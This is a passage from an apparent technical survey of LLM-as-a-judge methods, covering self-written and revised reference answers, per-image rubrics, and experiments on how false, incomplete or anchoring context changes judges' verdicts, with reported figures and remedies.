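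### The judge's own answer as a reference

Using the judge's own answer as the reference is cheap because it requires no people or stronger model. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this self-reference in *Do Before You Judge*. As in Zheng and colleagues' early test with GPT-4, the judge answers the question separately and then receives its own answer as the reference. It works through the question again, compares the answers and marks the other model's answer as correct or incorrect.

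In their sample problem, Leo has 20 apples, gives half away, buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie. The judge's own answer is 17 and the other model's is 11, so the judge has a clear reason to reject the 11. But if the judge had mistakenly reached 15, it would have had the same reason to reject a correct answer of 17.

Lin and colleagues tested eleven judges on 21 tasks of 100 questions each, using answers from three weaker models. They compared self-reference with an ordinary prompt, which also told the judge to solve the question first but showed it the answer it was marking at the same time. With the ordinary prompt, the judges were too lenient. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, the share of answers they approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

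Judges sometimes misgraded another model's wrong answer even when they could answer the question themselves. On MMLU Pro questions of this kind, their F1 scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 with the ordinary prompt and from 0.78 to 0.97 with self-reference. Self-reference probably helps because the judge commits to its own answer before the other model's mistake can sway it.

The study's main measure is how closely a judge's marking depends on its own knowledge. For each question, let $G$ be 1 if the judge answers correctly, $J$ be 1 if its verdict on the other model is right, and $A$ be 1 if the other model's answer is correct. The partial correlation between $G$ and $J$ removes the influence of $A$:

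$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}.$$

With the ordinary prompt, this was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset that Lin and colleagues highlight. Self-reference raised it by about 0.35 on average, and it then exceeded 0.5 in 22 of them.

The correlation can rise without verdicts becoming more accurate, because it rises both when a judge gets better at marking questions it can answer and when it gets worse at marking the others. Lin and colleagues found that both happened. On MMLU Pro, self-reference improved overall performance only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. The researchers expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

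A simplified calculation shows why there is a threshold. Take a pair with one right and one wrong answer, and a judge that knows the right answer with probability $s$ and approves only answers that match its own. If the judge is wrong, it rejects the right answer. With probability $m$, the wrong answer contains the same mistake as the judge's and wins. Otherwise the judge rejects both and has to guess. Label accuracy is then

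$$s + (1-s)\,\frac{1-m}{2}.$$

If $m$ is 0.6, roughly the overlap that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found between different models, a judge that knows 90% of the answers has an accuracy of 92%. Accuracy falls to 76% for a judge that knows 70% of the answers, and to 60% for one that knows half. A judge that labels 70% of these pairs correctly without a reference would gain from writing its own only if it knew more than 62.5% of the answers.

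When the judge can't answer the question correctly, this formula gives it an accuracy of only 20%, worse than guessing. Krumdick and colleagues' judges did better than that, perhaps because they didn't always follow their references. On questions the judges had got wrong, using their own references lowered agreement on pairs for all five, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance. On single responses, agreement rose for four of the five. This may be because a judge with a faulty reference will reject most answers, and most answers to hard questions may well be wrong.

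Self-reference has another drawback when the policy labels its own responses. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to approve a wrong response if they had written it, and that this bias was worse when they used their own references than when they had none. The self-written narratives in VLM-RLAIF carry a similar risk.

The method also helps little where the right answer is a matter of preference. For the tasks Lin and colleagues took from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the judge's own answer was a choice between two responses, which it then used to grade another model's choice between the same two. On MT-Bench's writing questions, the correlation reached 0.93 for Llama 3.1 405B. The judge was mostly checking whether the other model agreed with it. For someone collecting preference labels, the judge's first choice is already the label, so using it as a reference adds no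 new evidence.

### Revising the response under review

Even a correct reference can count against good responses that take a different approach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, avoid this by having a model improve the response and using the improved version as the reference. For a request $x$, a response $y$ and criteria $a$, the reference is

$$r^* = \mathcal{R}(y \mid x, a),$$

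where $\mathcal{R}$ is the revising model. For a pair, the system picks one response at random to revise. The reviser also sees the other response, with a warning that it may be flawed.

In one example, the user asks which word group "happy" and "joyful" belong to. The first response is "Happy -> Emotions" and the second is "Emotions". GPT-4's own answer was that the words are synonyms. With that as the reference, the judge criticised both responses for not mentioning synonyms and chose the first. The revised reference was the single word "Emotions", identical to the second response. With that reference, the judge chose the second response, which the dataset labels as correct. If the reviser had started from the first response, the reference might have favoured that one instead.

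Human-written references can still make a judge agree less with people when a task has many good answers. When GPT-4 rated story endings, its correlation with human ratings (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.24 without a reference, 0.18 with a human-written ending and 0.25 with a revised one. In one story, a two-year-old is eating an apple. He chokes on it in the human ending and drops some apples in the response being rated. GPT-4 gave the response 1 when shown the human ending and 3 when shown the revised one, while people gave it 3.8. In translation, where good answers are more alike, human references raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.41, and revised ones did about as well.

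Zhang and colleagues also varied the context's author and form together, using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The table shows the judge's accuracy on three sets of human preferences.

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama, from scratch | 74.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama, revised response | 75.2% | 64.7% | 57.8% | 65.9% |
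| GPT-4, from scratch | 78.0% | 65.5% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4, revised response | 79.3% | 67.1% | 64.9% | 70.4% |

Using GPT-4 instead of Llama as the author added about four points. Revising the response instead of writing a new answer added only 0.8 points with Llama as the author and 1.6 with GPT-4. A developer who can make only one improvement should probably choose a better author.

The form of the reference mattered more when GPT-4 both wrote it and judged the responses. On AlpacaFarm, which contains many open-ended requests, GPT-4's accuracy was 70.9% without a reference, 67.7% with an answer written from scratch and 72.9% with a revised response. On LLMBar, where the correct response has to follow a precise instruction, the answer from scratch did slightly better than the revision (79.9% against 79.0%), and both did better than no reference (72.6%). The gains are not simply due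 to the extra computation, since a majority vote over three verdicts without a reference raised GPT-4's accuracy by at most 2.3 points on any of the three sets.

The main danger of revision is that the response's errors can remain in the reference. If the reviser overlooks a false claim, it appears in both texts, and the judge misses the mistake because the texts agree. Zhang and colleagues report that a language model rated the revised texts 4.75 out of 5 for correctness, against about 3.2 for the originals. These ratings suggest that few obvious errors remain, but the rater could overlook the same subtle errors as the reviser.

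Choosing at random which response to revise limits the damage. Suppose that one response is right and the other contains an error, which the reviser finds with probability $d$, and that the judge prefers whichever response matches the reference. The label is always correct if the reviser starts from the right response, and correct with probability $d$ if it starts from the wrong one, so label accuracy is

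$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2}.$$

A judge without a reference would be as accurate as one with a revised reference if it found the error as often as the reviser does and guessed when it missed it. Revision therefore helps with factual errors only if a model finds more of them when editing than when judging, or if a stronger model does the editing. The reviser's missed errors do more harm when the judge scores a single response, because each one counts in that response's favour.

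### A rubric for each image

A rubric depends on the user's request, but a description need not. For the weightlifting video, a description might cover the gym, the weights and the order of the lifts. If the user asked only whether the last lift succeeded, a rubric might need just one essential item, that the response gives the correct outcome. The judge would still have to determine the outcome unless the rubric stated it.

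Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, do include such facts. Each item in their rubrics has a criterion, a reference with the relevant fact from the image, and a weight from 1 to 3. The judge gives the response a score $s_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item, and the total is

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

A response that fails an essential item with weight 3 but satisfies two minor items with weight 1 each therefore earns 2 points out of 5.

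Frontier models write the rubrics before the judge scores any responses. Several models each draft a rubric independently, and a further prompt merges the drafts, so one model's misreading of the image is less likely to end up in the final version. The models receive the dataset's answers only if these are reliable.

Yu and colleagues tested the rubrics on five sets of preference pairs, leaving out ties. GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric.

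| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VisionArena | WildVision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 75.8% | 65.5% | 70.7% | 74.1% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| With rubric | 82.1% | 73.5% | 69.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.4% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 71.8% | 73.9% |
| With rubric | 83.0% | 72.5% | 68.9% | 76.8% | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 69.8% | 74.9% |

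With rubrics, the two Qwen judges did about as well on average as GPT-5.4. The smaller one improved by 3.1 points, mostly on the first two benchmarks. The larger one improved by only 1.2 points, and asking it to reason step by step had already produced half of that gain. Both judges got worse on MLLM-as-a-Judge, by 1.6 and 3.3 points, possibly because people's choices there depended on qualities that the rubrics left out.

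The comparison with GPT-5.4 favours the Qwen judges, because frontier models had already extracted the important facts from the images and put them in the rubrics. It also doesn't show which part of the rubric helped, since Yu and colleagues did not test the criteria without the facts, or an ordinary description without the criteria. By the earlier reasoning about coverage, a rubric's facts should help more than a general caption's, because the writer selects them for the question.

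The rubrics also produced better training data. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B with DPO on pairs of its own responses. Pairs chosen by rubric scores raised its average on three visual question-answering tests from 81.1 to 82.7, while pairs chosen by the outcome alone lowered it to 75.8. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that a response can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Still, a fall of more than five points is surprising, and the pairs may also have differed in length or style.

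Rubrics can help with long professional tasks too. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, adding rubrics raised the correlation between an AI judge's scores and those of human experts from 0.20 to 0.62. The judge still overrated the models' work, so the rubrics improved its ranking of responses more than they corrected its leniency.

### Cost, coverage and independence

Human-written references are too expensive for most preference datasets. Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions each took about an hour to create. At that rate, one person would need about 30 working years to write the 60,000 references that Shi and colleagues obtained from DeepSeek-V3 for about $40.

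Revised references take more work to produce overall than ordinary references or rubrics, because each can be used for only one response or pair. Comparing ten pairs per request, as Shi and colleagues did, would require 600,000 revised references instead of 60,000 ordinary ones.

A revision of a response has the advantage of covering the points that the response makes. A reference answer written from scratch may not mention them, and a rubric covers only what its writer expected to matter. But the writer of a reference answer or rubric can work without seeing the responses, so errors in the responses don't influence what they write. This independence is incomplete if the same model writes both the context and the responses.

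A reasonable compromise is to have a strong model write the context and people check the parts most likely to be wrong. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and most of the benefit from human references came on the questions it got wrong. A developer can't know in advance which questions a model will get wrong, but disagreement between models is a useful sign. Yu and colleagues use it to select difficult questions for their training data. Disagreement won't reveal a mistake that all the models share, so people should also check a random sample of the questions on which the models agree.

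Letting the judge search for evidence could reduce the need for human checks, because a search can turn up facts that none of the models could supply. But the judge would have to choose what to look up, and it might never check a false claim that seemed plausible. None of these studies gave the judge a search tool, so they do not show how much more accurate its labels would be with one.

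## Tests with wrong, conflicting or incomplete context

Some context will be wrong or incomplete, whoever writes it. A judge can fail by ignoring context it should have used or by relying on flawed context. Researchers have tested for both failures by changing the context while keeping the response the same, and some models, including GPT-4.1, have shown both.

### False reference answers

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether thirteen judges would follow a reference answer that contradicted what they had learned in training. They took questions from four public sets, NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time), and replaced each correct reference with a different answer. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same set. For example, Bing Russell replaced Shere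 Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

GPT-4o wrote two responses to each question, one giving the original answer and one giving the replacement. The judge marked each response against each reference, which makes four pairings. Its task was to pass a response that matched the reference and fail one that didn't, whatever the truth. These are the results for seven of the judges on SciQ with random swaps:

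| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Passes the response that matches the false reference | Fails the true response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
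| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

The last two columns both measure correct marking, and their average is the accuracy with a false reference, apart from a small discrepancy in the published figures for Qwen3-30B with reasoning. They show that judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. GPT-4o failed nearly every response, as if a response had to be true and also match the reference. The small Qwen3 reasoning model passed nearly every response, as if either were enough. Llama-3.3-70B mostly judged responses by whether they were true and disregarded the reference.

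Plausible swaps lowered scores much less than random swaps did. On SciQ, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 92.0% to 78.8%, GPT-4o from 99.1% to 77.1%, and GPT-5 from 99.4% to 98.1%. Errors in real reference answers are usually plausible too, so these figures are a better guide to ordinary use than the random-swap results.

### The judge's own beliefs

To find out why judges ignored the references, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly. Where its answer differed from the dataset's, they used the judge's answer as the replacement reference. On NQ-Open, the judges marked almost as accurately with the replacement as with the original. This suggests that judges can follow an altered reference when they agree with it, and that replacing a reference does little harm in itself.

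The researchers conclude that judges put their own knowledge ahead of the reference. But on these questions the original reference was the one that contradicted the judge's answer, and the judges evidently followed it about equally well, so disagreement alone is not enough to make a judge ignore a reference. The judges had probably been unsure of their answers, or recognised the right one when they saw it.

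Two other results suggest that judges' confidence in their own knowledge matters. Judges failed to follow a false reference more often when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They have a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson, for example, so they can rule out with confidence that he played the Elephant Man. They followed false references more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge is more likely to be out of date.

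Lee and colleagues also report that larger models are no more reliable in this respect. This is true of the Qwen2.5 judges, whose accuracy on SciQ with random swaps fell by 42 points at 7 billion parameters, 49 at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion. But the larger Qwen3 reasoning model did better than the smaller one. Accuracy fell by 40 points at 4 billion parameters and 14 at 30 billion, compared with 44 and 49 for the versions without reasoning. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, lost at most 2.8 points on any question set with either kind of swap.

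### When a judge should overrule the reference

Following the reference was correct in this test because the instructions required it. But someone collecting preference labels wants the better response to win, so they may prefer a judge that overrules a false reference.

As before, the table's accuracy in marking single responses can be read as label accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong response. But when the reference is false, the judge's chance of preferring the true response is 100% minus its accuracy in the table. GPT-5 follows instructions best, so its chance is only 5%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 64% for Llama-3.3-70B.

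The better judge depends on how often references are wrong. With plausible swaps, GPT-5 would label 99.4% of these pairs correctly when the reference is right and 1.9% when it is wrong, while Llama-3.3-70B would label 92.0% and 21.2% correctly. GPT-5 would produce more accurate labels unless more than about 28% of the references were wrong. Most datasets presumably have a lower error rate than that, although Krumdick and colleagues found errors in 15 of MT-Bench's 40 references (37.5%).

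Ideally, a judge would overrule a reference only when its own answer was more likely to be right. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one that disagreed with the reference. That disagreement was defensible. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which the dataset took to be about the cast of the 2003 film. The response read it more naturally, as asking for the two characters' names, and said they have none. The judge marked the response correct.

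Judges don't reliably overrule a reference when they should. Krumdick and colleagues found that deliberately wrong references misled the judges they tested, and Lin and colleagues found that a judge may also rely on its own wrong answer.

### A record with gaps

Context can also mislead a judge without containing a false statement. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied judges that check whether an answer cites a document still in force. The documents were RFCs, the numbered papers that define internet standards. The publisher's index lists which RFCs have replaced others, so the correct verdicts were already known.

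The researchers chose 48 cases in which a new document had replaced an old one. For each, they wrote an answer that the judge should flag because it cited the old document, and paired it with three correct answers as controls. The first control cited the new document. The second cited the old document but concerned a date before its replacement, to catch judges that flag any old citation. The third cited an older document that a newer one had updated without replacing, to catch judges that flag a citation whenever something newer exists. The date control was useful in a pilot, where Qwen2.5-32B flagged 42 of the 48 faulty answers but also 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date.

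The judge always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document, with no sentence stating that one replaced the other. In most versions, it also saw a line from a record of replacements. With a complete record, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup program would have done the same. The researchers then removed half the replacements, so the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 faults involving these documents each judge caught for the right reason.

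| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and the same happened when the researchers removed a different random half. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made little difference, although the second statement was true. The judges treated a missing entry as evidence that nothing had changed.

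The judges did not comment on most of the faults they missed. When the researchers added an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, and the other judges used it for three at most. Gemini may therefore have detected many of the conflicts but had no suitable way to report them.

Trusting the record was not unreasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. It also reduced false flags on the 48 documents that had only been updated. Without a record, the judges wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of them. With the incomplete record, which was correct about these documents, Claude flagged 4 and the other judges flagged none.

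Averaging the share of all 48 faults caught and the share of updated documents correctly passed gives one score that reflects both the benefit and the harm of adding a record. Compared with no record, a record with half its entries missing lowered this score by 12 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT-5.5 and 2 for Gemma, and raised it by 1 for Claude. Only Gemini's loss is large for a sample of this size.

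### Scores, labels and assurances

Judges also give weight to earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. The note lowered the average scores of seven judges, by between 0.03 points (Llama-3.3-70B) and 0.71 points (Claude 4.5 Sonnet). The share of scores at or above 4, the threshold for acceptance, fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

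The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 usually gave a 5 without the note. With the note, it almost always gave a score beginning with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, lower earlier scores did lead to lower new ones. Some of the effect may also come from telling the model that the text is a revision, since the note always included this.

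A verdict about one response could change a preference label, whereas a shift that affected both responses equally would not. A second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of such a verdict. GPT-4.1 classified messages for a company that checks marketing campaigns, and people supplied the correct labels. On 219 messages, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label as an earlier verdict reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. On another 222 messages, which an earlier model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% correctly without seeing the earlier label and 11.3% when it saw it.

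The direction of a false claim also matters. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes from an analysis tool and had them look for security flaws in pairs of program functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. Some notes falsely stated that a vulnerable function had the necessary safety check, and others falsely stated that a repaired function lacked it.

The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes about the code, but only 64% when given the false assurances. The false alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. In a follow-up with seven more models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not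 significantly reduce accuracy in any.

When Liu and Gao prompted deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. These similar rates suggest that false assurances are not much harder to disprove, even though the model has to establish that something is absent. The model could find most of the errors but did not check for them unless prompted.

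Supportive text has a similar effect when judges assess answers about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges saw an image, a question and a wrong answer, with or without a plausible explanation of the answer. With the explanation, they accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without it. In an example from *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a judge accepted a wrong response after the researchers added a fuller description of a bag to the question. To justify this, it cited the "flat, rectangular shape" mentioned in the description instead of the photograph.

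These results seem to contradict those of Lee and colleagues, whose judges often ignored the context they were given. The most likely explanation is that judges rely on context when they would be uncertain without it. Most of the judges could already answer SciQ's questions, but it is harder to be certain whether one standard replaces another or how good a text is. If this explanation is right, a judge that is poor at reading video will usually follow a narrative even if the narrative is false.

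### True details that the context leaves out

A correct description can still lead to a wrong label if the judge treats it as complete, as Ahn and colleagues' judge seems to have done with the weightlifting narrative. Any true detail that the description omits may then look like a hallucination.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, found signs of this problem when GPT-4o judged legal answers. GPT-4o marked its own answers to questions about Korean fire-safety law, using the fire agency's official replies as references, and two of the researchers marked the same answers. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 88.3% of the time, and in nearly all of its errors it was too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers they considered correct but accepted only 3% of those they considered incorrect.

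Chae and colleagues attribute most of the wrong rejections to short official replies, which led the judge to mark down answers with more specific details. They don't report how many cases fit this explanation, and their example elsewhere of the judge's strictness is an answer with too little detail. In the one case they print, someone asked whether any vehicle ramps open to the outside air are exempt from needing fire detectors. The official reply named one exemption that might apply and advised consulting the fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed eight exemptions, most of them irrelevant to a ramp. The judge may have rejected the answer because of the irrelevant material or the missing advice, rather than the extra detail.

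*Describe Anything* (2025), which presents a system for captioning selected parts of images and videos, examined a benchmark that uses reference captions to detect hallucinations. The paper reports that the benchmark counted correct details about a person's gestures and expression as hallucinations because the reference caption didn't mention them. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to leave out true details.

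Kumar and colleagues' test on news summaries is the closest measurement of this effect. Adding a reference summary to the article more than doubled the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged. A similar test for captions would delete one true detail from a description and count how often the judge stopped preferring the answer that mentions it. Shah and colleagues' experiment has this design, but with missing replacements instead of missing details.

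Their results also call for a change to the earlier calculation, in which a description that covered half of the deciding facts and was right about 80% of them raised label accuracy from 60% to 70%. That calculation assumed that the judge would still be 60% accurate on the other half. If the judge instead counts a true detail as less likely because the description omits it, its accuracy there might fall to 40%. Overall accuracy would then be 60%, the same as without the description. Low coverage can therefore do harm even if everything in the description is correct.

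### Which remedies worked

Better prompts have done little to stop judges from ignoring references. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o. With the original prompt, its accuracy averaged 25 points lower with a false reference than with a true one, across the four question sets and both kinds of swap. Telling the model to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 18 points, while adding worked examples left it at 25.

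Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap only to 23 points, and its effects varied widely. With plausible swaps on FreshQA, the gap fell from 8 points to 2, but with random swaps on SciQ, it rose from 49 to 66. The researchers read 50 explanations of cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in every case GPT-4o had explicitly overruled the reference. They suggest training judges on examples where the reference conflicts with the judge's own knowledge, but did not test this.

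Warnings worked better against deference, at least for some judges. Telling the judges that the record was incomplete restored nearly all the lost catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5, and returned Claude to the level it had reached with no record. Gemma recovered only 5 of its 13 lost catches. Most of the false alarms on updated documents also came back, which Shah and colleagues take to mean that the judges had gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing both sources. Still, all four judges scored 1 to 6 points higher with the record and the warning than with no record, on the average of faults caught and updated documents passed. These differences are small, but they suggest that an incomplete record can still be worth including if the judges are told it is incomplete.

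A warning to disregard earlier scores was less successful. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a single summary, the note lowered the score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. But on the 219 marketing messages, the same warning eliminated the loss of accuracy. The safest remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt when the judge doesn't need them.

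Liu and Gao reworded the tool's assurances as claims to verify, and deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45% with the same wording, which could be due to chance. Similar instructions for captions therefore call for caution. The prompt for a baseline judge in *ClaimDiff-RL*, for example, states that the reference caption may be incomplete and instructs the judge not to penalise correct details missing from it. This is sensible advice, but a developer would need to test whether a particular judge follows it.

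Checking the context in a separate step gave more dependable results. Liu and Gao had the model compare each of the tool's claims with the code, then asked for a verdict, listing the claims it had rejected. In a preplanned test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy with true notes. Detection by a second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, listing the rejected claims had worked better than silently removing them.

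A judge of videos could check a narrative against the frames in the same way before comparing the answers. The benefit would depend on how well the judge reads the frames, and a judge that wrote the narrative itself might repeat its own mistakes. The check would also miss anything the narrative left out, so the judge would still need to look for evidence of each answer's claims.
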